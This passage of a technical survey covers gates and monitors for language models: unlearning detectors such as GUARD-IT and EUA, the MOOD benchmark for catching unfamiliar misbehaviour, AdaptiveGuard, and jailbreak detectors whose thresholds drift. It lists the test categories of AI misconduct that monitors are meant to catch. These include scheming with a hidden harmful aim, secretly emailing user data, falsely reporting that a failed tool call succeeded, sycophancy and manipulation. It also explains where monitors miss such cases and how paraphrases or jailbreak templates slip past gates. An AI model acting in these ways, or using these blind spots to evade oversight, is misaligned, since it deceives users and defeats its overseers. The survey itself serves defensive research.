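A paraphrase might be enough to bypass the detector, though this is an inference from the design. Gao and colleagues tested character replacements, which lowered the AUROC against retained authors by at most 0.008 and raised the share of forget-set questions answered after the third request from 15.5 to 17.4 per cent. This test is too narrow to support their conclusion that the detector is hard to bypass, because a question with altered characters keeps most of its original words in order, while a paraphrase may share few of them. They also acknowledge that RoBERTa handles long and complex contexts poorly. It could not, for instance, recognise a topic that a user wants deleted if only an earlier conversation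 makes the topic clear.

The error has been measured for GUARD-IT. This system sorts the forget set into clusters by topic and compares each request with the cluster centres, using a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters. If the cosine similarity to any centre is at least 0.55, the gate fires and changes the activation *h* at an early layer to

$$h'=(h-\alpha\hat v)\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h-\alpha\hat v\rVert}$$

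where *v̂* is a direction associated with the matching clusters, after removal of what they share with retained data. The fraction restores the original length, so only the direction of *h* changes.

The gate fired on 86 per cent of forget-set questions and 1 per cent of unrelated inputs. When the researchers wrapped the questions in seven jailbreak templates, it fired on 74 per cent. The forget-set questions it missed, about one in seven without an attack and one in four with the templates, reached the unmodified model. Under the templates, the answers had an average ROUGE-L of 0.37, compared with 0.63 when the gate was off. ROUGE-L measures word overlap with the true answer and is 1 for an exact copy.

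*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* also reports that its gate is invariant to paraphrase. This is plausible for an encoder trained to place texts on the same topic close together. It suggests that if O3 is weak to paraphrase, the weakness depends on the encoder, and a better one could reduce it.

Even if the detector catches every relevant question, anyone who has the weights can remove O3's adapter or GUARD-IT's stored directions and recover the original model, including the knowledge. The GUARD-IT paper therefore recommends its method only for models whose weights stay private, and warns that the stored directions also need protection because they come from the forget set.

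### EUA: energy over the vocabulary

EUA changes the model's weights and also gates its answers. Both steps use the energy score *E<sub>i</sub>*, which EUA computes at each position *i* of the answer from the logits of every token in the vocabulary. Yang and colleagues interpret low energy as a sign that the model has an answer, and high energy as a sign that it has none and picks words more or less at random.

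Training combines ordinary cross-entropy on retained data with a version of the two-margin loss:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\Big[\sum_{\text{forget}}\max(0,\,m_u-E_i)^2+\sum_{\text{retained}}\max(0,\,E_i-m_r)^2\Big]$$

EUA computes its margins from the original model's logits. At each position, it sorts the logits and uses the energy of the upper half as *m<sub>r</sub>*, the margin for retained answers, and the energy of the lower half as *m<sub>u</sub>*, the margin for forget-set answers.

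Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens with logits of 12, 8, 2 and 0. The energy over all four and the energy over the upper half both round to −12.02, while the energy over the lower half is −2.13. A retained answer therefore meets its margin before training starts, and its loss term only keeps its energy from rising. A forget-set answer has to move from −12.02 to −2.13, the energy it would have without the two highest-logit tokens.

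After training, the gate averages the five highest token energies in a complete answer and compares the result with the midpoint threshold. The model must therefore write the whole answer before the gate can show or withhold it.

On a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that had to forget 5 per cent of the authors, the two groups separated cleanly:

| Answers | Energy |
|---|---|
| Forget set, average | −12.08 |
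| Forget set, lowest | −15.63 |
| Threshold | −20.61 |
| Retained, highest | −23.88 |
| Retained, average | −29.15 |

The model has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, so the energy would be −11.8 if all their logits were zero. The energies of the forget-set answers are close to that value.

High energy doesn't guarantee that knowledge is gone, because a network could satisfy the forget-set margin by lowering all its logits equally, which would leave the probability of the true answer unchanged. In the experiments, however, training did remove the answers. When the same model was trained to forget 10 per cent of the authors, the probability it gave to paraphrases of the true answers fell from 0.993 to 0.003.

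Averaging only the five highest energies keeps a few uncertain words from being averaged away in a long answer. Yang and colleagues call the result independent of length, but the highest values tend to be higher in longer answers. If token energies varied independently around −33 with a standard deviation of 3, the score would average −29.4 for an answer of 20 tokens and −25.1 for one of 500. The longer answer would be about half as far from the threshold as the shorter one.

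### How EUA performed in tests

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, EUA detected every forget-set question, whether the model had to forget 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. The retention score, which runs from 0 to 10, fell from 7.456 to 7.448 at 5 per cent and to 7.433 at 10 per cent. The loss was larger on the smallest Llama model, where the score fell from 7.370 to 6.694 at 10 per cent.

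The detection rate covers only forget-set questions, and training had raised the energy of the answers to these same questions. The detector missed none of the 400, so its true miss rate on such questions is probably below 1 per cent, but this is weak evidence of how well it would detect new questions about the same authors.

The detection rate also stayed at 100 per cent "after attack". Yang and colleagues wrote the attack prompts in this comparison for the rival methods, for example to cancel an instruction not to discuss an author. EUA has no such instruction. Its reply quality score was identical to three decimals before and after the attack, so it is unclear what attack, if any, EUA faced.

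Three other tests on the 3-billion-parameter model are more informative. The researchers translated TOFU into French, put two role-play jailbreaks before the questions, and retrained the model on the forget set for one pass (relearning). The forgetting score below runs from 0 to 1 and combines four measures, including word overlap and the probability of the true answer.

| Test | Forgetting, 5% of authors | Forgetting, 10% of authors | Word overlap, 10% |
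|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.905 | 0.948 | 0.065 |
| French | 0.902 | 0.941 | 0.079 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.897 | 0.941 | 0.075 |
| Relearning | 0.858 | 0.912 | 0.106 |

Relearning had a larger effect on real text. The MUSE benchmark tests whether models can be made to forget Harry Potter books or BBC news articles. EUA reduced the model's score on questions about the books from 58.3 to 0, and one pass of relearning raised it to 15.7. With other methods that edit weights, the score rose back to between 30.1 and 46.1. EUA therefore resisted relearning better, but the model still regained more than a quarter of its original score.

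The jailbreaks were fixed texts, not optimised to lower the energy. An attacker with access to the weights could search for a prompt that lowers it, as attacks on image detectors searched for inputs, but nobody has tested this on EUA. The French test lacks a control group, like the language tests of T3. If a change of language raises the energy of every answer, EUA would refuse harmless French questions as well as forget-set ones.

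### Questions that neither set covers

EUA's loss sets the energy only of forget-set and retained answers. If high energy means that the model has not learned an answer, other questions whose answers it never learned may also exceed the threshold, and a user who asks about an obscure village could get a refusal. This is an inference, because Yang and colleagues report no refusal rate or energies for harmless questions outside the two sets.

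Some indirect evidence favours EUA. TOFU's measure of general usefulness covers real authors and world facts, and on the 3-billion-parameter model it was 0.654 before training and 0.653 after, so the model clearly kept that knowledge. The scores also show whether the gate would let the model use it, but only if the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers.

EUA reduced performance on retained material more on other benchmarks. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security with multiple-choice questions. EUA lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 64.6 to 25.7 per cent, about the level of guessing among four options. But it also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 58.5 to 52.6 per cent, even though MMLU was the retained data. GUARD-IT, which doesn't change the weights, lowered the same model's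 MMLU accuracy only from 58.9 to 58.1 per cent, though it had to suppress only the security questions. On MUSE, EUA lowered the score on retained questions from 67.0 to 50.5 for the books and from 54.3 to 39.1 for the news.

Facts closely related to the forgotten ones are a harder case. The retained authors in TOFU resemble the forgotten ones in format, but facts about one author rarely depend on facts about another. In practice, a person might want their address deleted from a model but their job retained.

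One of O3's experiments shows that an unlearning gate can also affect requests similar to those the model was made to forget. The researchers had a model forget three domains of CLINC150, a collection of short user requests that the model sorts by purpose. Accuracy on the collection's other domains was 97.0 per cent with the penalty that keeps successive deletions at right angles to each other, and 21.8 per cent without it. Accuracy on two unrelated tasks hardly changed. The penalty acts only on the adapter, so the detector must have been loading the adapter for many requests in the retained domains. O3 stayed accurate there because the adapter did little harm when trained with the penalty.

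The evidence for the other two systems, GUARD-IT and EUA, comes from the MUSE news articles. A model retrained without the deleted articles still scored 33.1 on questions about them, presumably because of related articles, general knowledge and some accidental word overlap. GUARD-IT lowered the score to 0.7 and EUA to 0.8, so both suppressed answers that a model could have given without seeing the deleted text. A developer may want this extra suppression for hazardous knowledge, but for a privacy request it withholds information that nobody asked to delete.

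### Confident wrong answers and later fine-tuning

A model can also replace a forgotten fact with an invented one. Older unlearning methods lower the probability of the true answer but do not control which other answers become more likely. Yang and colleagues found that during such training, the model's confidence often fell and then rose again as it settled on new, wrong answers. After training with one method, a model described a fictional author's parents as a marine biologist and an artist, although in TOFU they are a paramedic and a lawyer.

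Energy would be poor at detecting this, because a confidently invented answer can have energy as low as a true one. EUA's training works against the problem on the forget set, where no answer in the tested sample came within 4.9 of the threshold, but its loss does not cover other questions about the same people. A question that combines a forgotten author with a familiar subject might produce a fluent, invented answer with low energy, but no experiment has tested this.

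Fine-tuning after unlearning raises a similar doubt. The threshold comes from the original model's logits, and cross-entropy training does not constrain their overall level, so later fine-tuning on new material could shift the energies while the threshold stays the same. The relearning test offers some reassurance, since the model's replies still scored well as refusals after one pass over the forget set. But the test used only a single pass and only that data. Yang and colleagues did not test further training on other material, such as medical records, which might raise the energy of retained answers or lower that of forgotten ones.

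O3 and GUARD-IT should be less exposed to this problem because their gates process the question with a separate encoder, whose scores don't change when the language model is fine-tuned. Fine-tuning could still make the adapter or the stored directions less effective, so a developer would have to check both how often the gate fires and what happens after it fires.

### What suppression reveals

Someone may want to find out what a model was made to forget, for example whether a particular person asked for their data to be deleted. Researchers study this with membership-inference attacks, which use the probabilities a model gives to a text to guess whether the text was in its training data.

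Before unlearning, five such attacks could distinguish TOFU's forget set from unseen examples with an AUROC near 1. With GUARD-IT active, the AUROC fell to about 0.25 for four of them and 0.71 for the fifth. Ideal forgetting would give 0.5. At 0.25, the forget-set answers had become less likely than answers the model had never seen. An attacker who knows this can reverse the attack's predictions and get an AUROC of 0.75, so the suppression helps reveal what was deleted.

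O3 appears to do better, with a value of about 0.55 in most versions of one attack. But Gao and colleagues tested whether the attack could separate forget-set questions used in training from others on the same subject. The gate should fire on both groups, so the test can't show whether the gate's firing reveals the deleted subject.

O3's answers to the science questions may also reveal information about the correct options. After the last request, its accuracy on the forget set was 9.3 per cent. A model that had lost the knowledge would guess, and guessing is right at least 10 per cent of the time on questions with ten or fewer options. Either the model often failed to choose an option, or it chose the right one less often than chance. In the second case, its answers would help an attacker rule out wrong options.

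EUA's refusals are more explicit, repeating the question and often citing copyright or privacy. Someone could ask the model about a list of names and note which ones produce such a reply. No published test measures how well this would work, and the answer depends on how EUA handles questions about people the model has no information about. If it refuses only questions about people whose data was deleted, each refusal identifies one of them. If it also refuses questions about unknown people, a refusal reveals little about deletion, but many harmless questions go unanswered for a false reason.

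## Flagging unfamiliar conversations for review: the MOOD benchmark

An unlearning gate responds to material that a developer has listed in advance, but an escalation gate should also catch misbehaviour that nobody has listed. This is hard to test because published guard models have already been trained on large safety datasets, so researchers can't easily find a kind of misbehaviour that is new to the models. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues avoided this problem with a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). They trained their own monitors on deliberately narrow data, then tested them on seven kinds of misbehaviour left out of that data.

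### Training data and held-out failures

The guard models learned from 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts came from hh-rlhf, the dataset on which T3 failed, but the responses were new. A language model wrote them to a requested level of harmfulness, and another model scored the results. The held-out sets were:

| Set | Conversations | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | The user disguises a harmful request, for example with a simple cipher |
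| Missing tools | 1,458 | The assistant pretends that a failed or non-existent function call worked |
| Hidden tool calls | 1,488 | The assistant secretly calls a function, for example to email the user's data to someone |
| Insecure code | 1,998 | The assistant writes code with a security hole |
| Scheming | 1,006 | The assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful aim and a plan to hide it |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | The assistant flatters the user and endorses whatever they believe |
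| Controlling | 1,499 | The assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful actions |

In the last three sets, the prompts are ordinary and only the responses are unusual. In one missing-tools conversation, a user asks for a playlist called "Gym Beats". The function returns an error, but the assistant says the playlist is ready. In the training data, function calls always succeed and count as safe.

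Feng and colleagues used a language model to check samples of the guard model's training conversations for each held-out behaviour. It flagged most of the behaviours in less than 3 per cent of the conversations, but flagged controlling behaviour in 7.8 per cent. The researchers attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the checking model. But the guard model did best on the controlling set, and some of that success may come from similar training examples.

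The base models' pretraining data certainly included text about flattery and insecure code. The researchers argue, however, that a guard model learns which behaviour to classify as unsafe mainly from the labelled examples it is trained on later. The guard model's poor results on several test sets support this argument.

### Adding the scores

The guard model is a language model with an added output that scores how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. For the perplexity detector, the researchers fine-tuned a second copy of the base model on the safe conversations and computed perplexity over every token in a conversation, including the user's. For Mahalanobis distance, they fitted a normal distribution to the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of each safe conversation.

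They then add the guard score and the detector score:

$$S(x)=S_{\text{guard}}(x)+\lambda\,S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

The weight *λ* is needed because Mahalanobis distances typically lie between 50 and 100, while guard scores are much smaller. Feng and colleagues choose the largest *λ* that doesn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so no held-out failure influences the choice. When they use both detectors, they first average the two normalised scores. The threshold is set so that 1 per cent of 2,160 familiar safe conversations, or about 22, exceed it.

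When the two scores are added, a guard model that is confidently wrong can cancel the detector's warning, which can't happen under a rule that flags a conversation when either score is high. Suppose *λ* is 0.1 and the threshold is 6. A conversation with a guard score of −3 and a distance of 95 gets 6.5, and the gate flags it. With a guard score of −5 and the same distance, it gets 4.5 and passes.

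### What the detectors caught

These are the recalls for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters:

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
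| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven held-out sets alone, the averages are 31.3, 36.3, 38.1 and 39.2 per cent. The detectors add slightly more on this measure, but the best monitor still misses about three in five of the failures it was designed to find.

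Almost all of the improvement came from jailbreaks, scheming, sycophancy and controlling behaviour, which the guard model already caught fairly often. On the two function-calling sets and insecure code, no combination of guard model and detector reached 10 per cent recall. Adding perplexity lowered recall on both function-calling sets.

Feng and colleagues explain the perplexity results by dilution, the averaging problem described earlier for perplexity filters. A sycophantic reply contains many unlikely tokens because the flattery runs throughout, while a false claim about a function call may take only a few words in a long conversation. Dilution explains why perplexity didn't help but not why recall fell. Recall probably fell because the threshold applies to the sum. Safe conversations with high perplexity raise the threshold, so an unsafe conversation with ordinary perplexity can fall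 below it.

For Mahalanobis distance, the researchers plotted the main directions of variation in the activations of a 32-billion-parameter guard model built on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations lay near that line, while function-calling conversations and insecure code lay further away. The paper reports that the Mahalanobis detector helped most on the sets furthest from the line.

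That is true only of relative gains. On this model, the detector raised recall from 0 to 3.2 per cent on insecure code, an infinite relative gain, and from 32.0 to 54.2 per cent on jailbreaks. In absolute terms, recall rose least on the distant sets. The plot shows that the activations contain some trace of the unfamiliar behaviour, but it was rarely strong enough for a conversation to cross the threshold.

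The source of the activations also mattered a good deal. When the researchers took them from the base model instead of the guard model, average recall on Gemma 2 9B was 39.4 per cent, barely above that of the guard model alone.

An ensemble of five guard models did no better than a single one, with an average recall of 37.1 per cent, because the five models made much the same mistakes. Asking an instruction-tuned model to rate each conversation worked better on hidden tool calls, catching 14.7 per cent of them, but its average recall was only 18.2 per cent. The model sometimes gave safe conversations very bad ratings, which forced the threshold to an extreme value.

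### Stricter thresholds, larger models and more varied training

The benefit of a detector depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. At a false-positive rate of 2 per cent on familiar conversations, adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 44.1 to 56.3 per cent. At 0.5 per cent, it raised recall only from 33.7 to 34.9 per cent. An operator with few reviewers needs a strict threshold, so would gain the least.

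Larger models generally made better monitors. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 monitor with both detectors had an average recall of 36.7 per cent, compared with 36.0 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter guard model without a detector. Feng and colleagues conclude that adding detectors improves recall more than a twentyfold increase in model size. The difference of 0.7 points is small, and the perplexity detector requires a second model, but the combined system is about a tenth the size of the larger guard model.

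The Gemma results are less encouraging. With both detectors, average recall rose from 34.8 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 45.7 at 9 billion, then fell to 40.8 at 27 billion. At the largest size, the detectors added only 0.4 points to the guard model's recall. The researchers suspect that the largest model was poorly trained, because they used the same settings for all sizes. Until someone retrains it, the evidence that the benefit will persist in much larger models comes mainly from the Qwen family.

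A developer could also train the guard model on more kinds of misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues tested the model on each of the seven held-out sets in turn, after adding the other six to its training data. Average recall was 51.8 per cent, compared with 39.2 per cent for the original guard model with both detectors. Recall rose to 81.6 per cent on scheming and 40.7 per cent on hidden tool calls, but was only 1.9 per cent on insecure code. The two function-calling sets resemble each other, so training on one partly prepares the model for the other.

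To allow for such similarities, the researchers trained six guard models, each with one extra set, and counted an unsafe conversation as caught if at least one model flagged it. Together, the models caught an average of 47.0 per cent. The researchers conclude that variety helps with some failures but not reliably. The comparison somewhat understates the value of variety, because six models with separate thresholds can together flag up to 6 per cent of familiar safe conversations, while the single model flags 1 per cent.

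*Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models* offers further evidence for training monitors on specific signs of misbehaviour. It describes simple classifiers that detect 18 such signs in a model's activations. They reached an AUROC of 0.935 on out-of-distribution benchmarks covering five kinds of misbehaviour, with few false alarms on harmless traffic. An AUROC can't be compared directly with recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate, but it suggests that monitors trained this way can also generalise to unfamiliar settings.

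### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The threshold limits false alarms only on familiar conversations. The guard model alone flagged none of the harmless Swahili translations. It flagged 98.4 per cent of them when combined with Mahalanobis distance, 10.9 per cent with perplexity, and 97.8 per cent with both.

The Mahalanobis monitor flagged nearly every harmless translation but only 2.7 per cent of the conversations in which the assistant lied about a function call. A change of language moves the activations much further than a lie does. Giving the detector enough weight to catch the lies would probably make the monitor flag almost anything unusual.

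The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data. The false-positive rate on Swahili fell from 98.4 to 7.6 per cent, and average recall on the unsafe sets stayed at 44.8 per cent. They take this as evidence that developers can "very easily remove false positives" once they have checked that the conversations are harmless.

It may seem surprising that 20 conversations among tens of thousands make such a difference. The formula for Mahalanobis distance suggests why. Suppose Swahili shifts the activations of every conversation by the same amount in the same direction, and this shift contributes *D*² to the squared distance. Adding *m* such conversations to *N* reference conversations widens the covariance in that direction, and the contribution falls to about

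$$D'^2=\frac{D^2}{1+\frac{m}{N}D^2}$$

With 40,000 reference conversations, 20 additions and a *D*² of 6,400, the new contribution is about 1,520. It can never exceed *N*/*m*, here 2,000, however far the Swahili conversations were from the rest. The additions have a large effect because the original distance was large.

The same calculation shows that the repair leaves the variance unchanged in directions unrelated to the Swahili shift, so a conversation in an unusual file format would remain as distant as before. The repair might help with conversations in another language if that language moves the activations in a similar direction, but MOOD tests only Swahili. The repair may also make harmful Swahili conversations look more familiar. This wouldn't show up in average recall, because the unsafe test sets were not in Swahili.

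If nobody has listed a shift in advance, the repair can begin only after the false alarms appear. A reviewer has to notice that the flagged conversations have something in common and confirm that they are harmless, which for Swahili requires reading the language or having a reliable translation. Collecting twenty examples for one new language is a modest amount of work, but the total depends on how many shifts appear and how often, which no published experiment measures. A new kind of misbehaviour could also appear as a group of similar conversations, and if a careless reviewer added those to the reference data, the detector would stop flagging them.

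### How many flags reviewers would receive

Suppose a service has a million conversations, of which 1,000 are unsafe. With both detectors, a recall of 45.7 per cent gives 457 correct flags, and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent gives 9,990 wrong ones. Reviewers receive about 10,450 conversations, of which 4.4 per cent are unsafe. Reading them all at three minutes each takes about 520 hours.

This assumes that all the harmless traffic is familiar. If 2 per cent of it resembles the Swahili conversations, the monitor flags 97.8 per cent of that part, nearly 20,000 conversations. The queue grows to about 29,800, and only 1.5 per cent of the flags are correct. The results for the other monitors with the same mixture of traffic are:

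| Monitor | Unsafe conversations caught | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 388 | 9,790 | 3.8% |
| With perplexity | 431 | 11,970 | 3.5% |
| With both detectors | 457 | 29,330 | 1.5% |
| With Mahalanobis, after the Swahili repair | 448 | 11,310 | 3.8% |

Using both detectors instead of perplexity alone catches 26 more unsafe conversations but adds about 17,400 false alarms, or nearly 670 for each additional unsafe conversation caught. If reviewers can read only 5,000 conversations picked at random from the queue, they find about 190 unsafe ones with the guard model alone and 77 with both detectors. Without the unfamiliar traffic, adding the detectors would raise the number they find from about 187 to 219.

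These figures use the published average recall, which includes familiar misbehaviour. If all 1,000 unsafe conversations were split equally among the seven held-out kinds, the monitor with both detectors would catch about 392.

Some deployed monitors send far fewer cases for human review. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests. A 1 per cent flag rate would have produced at least 100,000. The alert count doesn't measure how much the monitor missed. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, but employees may also overlook subtle misbehaviour.

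One way to reduce the load is to place automated reviewers between the first score and a person. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four such layers: probes on a model's activations, a model that reviews the conversation, an investigative agent, and then a further automated investigation. An unfamiliarity detector could feed a similar sequence. But automated reviewers also make mistakes. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues tested 22 language models on 3,010 examples of misbehaviour and matching harmless behaviour, and found that the models' reliability as monitors varied substantially. If an automated reviewer wrongly dismisses a case, a person never sees it.

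### AdaptiveGuard: retraining on flagged prompts

Flagged prompts can also serve as training data. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a guard model that retrains when it receives an unfamiliar prompt. They developed it with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose customer assistant runs on a language model. An existing guard model, Llama Guard, had caught 72 per cent of 100 plainly worded unsafe prompts, but only 12 per cent of the same prompts encoded in Base64, which writes data as letters and digits.

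AdaptiveGuard uses GPT-2 to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. Its training includes the two-margin energy loss described earlier, with about 17,000 jailbreaks as the outliers. But for detection it measures a prompt's Mahalanobis distance to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one, and takes the smaller. A plainly worded harmful request therefore counts as familiar, and the classifier has to catch it.

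Yang and colleagues compared Mahalanobis distance with the energy score, a likelihood ratio and disagreement within an ensemble. The test set had 1,050 jailbreak prompts of ten types and 954 familiar prompts, some safe and some unsafe. Mahalanobis distance did best, catching 95.5 per cent of the jailbreaks, and 96.8 per cent of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The energy score gave a worse balance of missed jailbreaks and false alarms at all three thresholds tested, even though the model had been trained to separate the groups by energy.

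The results imply about 33 false alarms among the familiar prompts, or 3.5 per cent, although the threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of the training prompts. The high recall may be partly due to differences in length, because the training prompts were all shorter than 100 characters, while many jailbreak templates are several paragraphs long. The detector might also flag a long, innocent complaint about a toll invoice.

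After flagging a prompt, AdaptiveGuard updates a small set of added weights on that prompt alone. For the median attack, two updates were enough to reach the best detection rate on 50 held-out prompts of the same type. Llama Guard models needed four under the same procedure. AdaptiveGuard's performance on familiar prompts barely changed during these updates, but the model started afresh for each attack. In another test, a single model learned all ten attacks in sequence. After its updates on each attack, it caught every held-out prompt of that type. The researchers don't report how that model performed on familiar prompts.

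However, every update in these experiments used a prompt the researchers knew was a jailbreak. They excluded the false alarms, which a deployed system can't do without a reviewer. One of the ten attacks translates harmful requests into Zulu. The updated model caught all the held-out Zulu attacks, but the researchers didn't test harmless Zulu prompts, so it may have learned to block any prompt in Zulu. If the model can learn an attack from two examples, mislabelling two harmless prompts may cause it to block a group of customers.

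The Swahili repair adds harmless conversations to the reference data, whereas AdaptiveGuard learns to block the prompts it flags. Both depend on someone having judged the flagged cases correctly, because unfamiliarity alone doesn't indicate which response is right. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* makes a related argument, that researchers should judge neural network monitors in general by the wrong predictions they catch, not by how well they recognise unfamiliar inputs.

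### When the gate escalates everything

In a new setting, every input may be unfamiliar. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies this with a classifier that uses weather and river-flow measurements to judge whether the Columbia River is warmer than 18 °C, a temperature that can harm salmon. The paper assigns a penalty of 1 to each expert review, 3 to each false alarm and 100 to each missed warm day.

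On familiar days, the system estimates the probability that the classifier is wrong and requests a review if the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of reviewing. If a day's measurements are too far from the training data by Mahalanobis distance, the system sets the probability of an error to at least one half. The expected cost is then at least 1.5 for a false alarm and at least 50 for a missed warm day, so with a perfect reviewer the system always requests a review on these days.

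When the researchers applied the system to ten other river stations, it escalated every day at every station, even with a threshold that only 1 per cent of the training days exceeded. Escalating was justified, because the classifier was wrong on 33.6 to 82.8 per cent of days at these stations. With a perfect reviewer and no limit on reviews, escalating everything had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, and a learned deferral rule had a lower cost at the other two.

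Escalation improves accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the classifier on the escalated cases. On the original river, the classifier was right on about 93 per cent of the escalated cases, so a reviewer with 90 per cent accuracy made the results worse. At the new stations, the classifier was right on at most about two-thirds of days, so a much less accurate reviewer would still help.

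Reviewing conversations is harder because so few of them are unsafe. If reviewers judged 95 per cent of both unsafe and harmless conversations correctly, they would confirm about 434 of the 457 unsafe conversations in the first example above. They would also wrongly report about 500 of the 9,990 harmless ones as unsafe, so more than half of their reports would be mistakes. If they read all one million conversations instead, they would find 950 unsafe ones and wrongly report nearly 50,000 harmless ones.

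A limit on reviews removes most of the benefit of escalating everything. Yu and colleagues also required each policy to review exactly 10, 30 or 50 per cent of days. The gate had flagged every day, so its flags couldn't be used to choose among them, and the system ranked the days by its estimated risk instead. This worked about as well as ranking by the classifier's plain confidence. With reviewers who were 95 per cent accurate and saw half the days, the daily cost was 1.773 using estimated risk, 1.778 using plain confidence and 1.865 with no review.

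Wundram and Baumgartner (2025), in *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, found similar problems with eye photographs used to diagnose glaucoma. When they added noise to the images, one learned rule tended to send doctors the cases the classifier would have got right and keep the harder ones. With rules based on the classifier's uncertainty, a small change in the threshold sometimes sent every image to a doctor, so an operator can escalate everything by accident even when the inputs haven't changed.

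Escalating everything is a reasonable fallback when there are few cases, the reviewers are better than the system and the decision can wait for them. A river station produces one case a day. A company that introduces its assistant in Swahili could begin with 200 conversations a day, have people read them all before the replies go out, and add the harmless ones to the reference data. With a million conversations a day, at three minutes each, reading them all would take more than 6,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Yu and colleagues recommend local calibration before anyone relies for long on a system that needs every case reviewed.

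## Thresholds that stop holding on new traffic and updated models

A threshold is fixed, but the scores depend on who uses the service and which model computes them. When either changes, a gate can fail in two ways. In a ranking failure, the detector no longer scores harmful inputs above harmless ones, so no threshold separates them well. In a threshold failure, the detector still ranks inputs well, but the scores have shifted, so the old threshold blocks too many harmless inputs or lets too many harmful ones through.

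Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful prompts are normally distributed with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of the harmless prompts and 75 per cent of the harmful ones. If a model update raises every score by 1, the gate flags 9 per cent and 95 per cent. If the update lowers every score by 1, it flags 0.04 per cent and 37 per cent. The AUROC is 0.98 in all three cases, because the order of the prompts hasn't changed.

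A developer can repair a threshold failure by choosing a new threshold. A ranking failure needs a different detector or different reference data.

### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues looked for both failures in five jailbreak detectors, using four open chat models and twelve families of attack. Four of the detectors read a model's internal signals:

- MTK looks at how harmful and harmless reference prompts rank as neighbours of a new prompt, layer by layer.
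- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations.

Only the fifth detector, windowed perplexity, computes a likelihood, and none of the five uses an energy score.

The researchers first set each threshold on 200 curated prompts from Dolly, allowing 5 per cent false alarms. They then applied it to harmless prompts that real users had typed, taken from two collections called ToxicChat and WildChat. MTK flagged between 11.6 and 27.2 per cent of the ToxicChat prompts, depending on the model. These are the results for windowed perplexity:

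| Model | False alarms, ToxicChat | False alarms, WildChat | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 16.2% | 15.6% | 34.3% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 | 12.2% | 16.4% | 28.6% | 23.3% |
| Mistral | 13.8% | 16.6% | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Vicuna | 17.4% | 16.4% | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Chance explains only part of this. With 200 calibration prompts, an unlucky sample could push the measured false alarm rate to about 9 per cent, and most of the detectors exceeded that. A larger calibration set would not have solved the problem. When the researchers calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat, it raised fewer false alarms than it did with the threshold set on Dolly.

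For MTK and the linear probe, Dolly had also supplied some of the harmless reference prompts. The calibration prompts were therefore especially similar to the reference prompts, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. Windowed perplexity has no reference prompts, so its drift must have another cause. Real users probably type more misspellings, code and rare languages than people who write instructions for a dataset, which could explain the drift, but the study did not test this.

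The low thresholds also made the detectors look better at catching attacks. On Llama 2, MTK caught 96.5 per cent of attacks with the Dolly threshold but flagged 23.6 per cent of harmless ToxicChat prompts. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, it caught 57.0 per cent of attacks and flagged 5.4 per cent of harmless prompts.

### High AUROC with low recall

The results behind the averages differ widely between attack families. One family, SAA, adds an adversarial suffix to a harmful request inside a fixed template. On Llama 2, MTK separated SAA prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.942 but caught only 11.4 per cent of them at the ToxicChat threshold. When the researchers loosened the threshold enough to raise the false alarm rate from 5.4 to 7.6 per cent, MTK caught all of them.

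The test set had 500 harmless prompts, so those two rates are 27 and 38 false alarms. Almost 90% of the SAA prompts therefore scored in a narrow band with only 11 harmless prompts. The threshold was just above that band, as it was for the hypothetical detector with an AUROC of 0.90 and zero recall.

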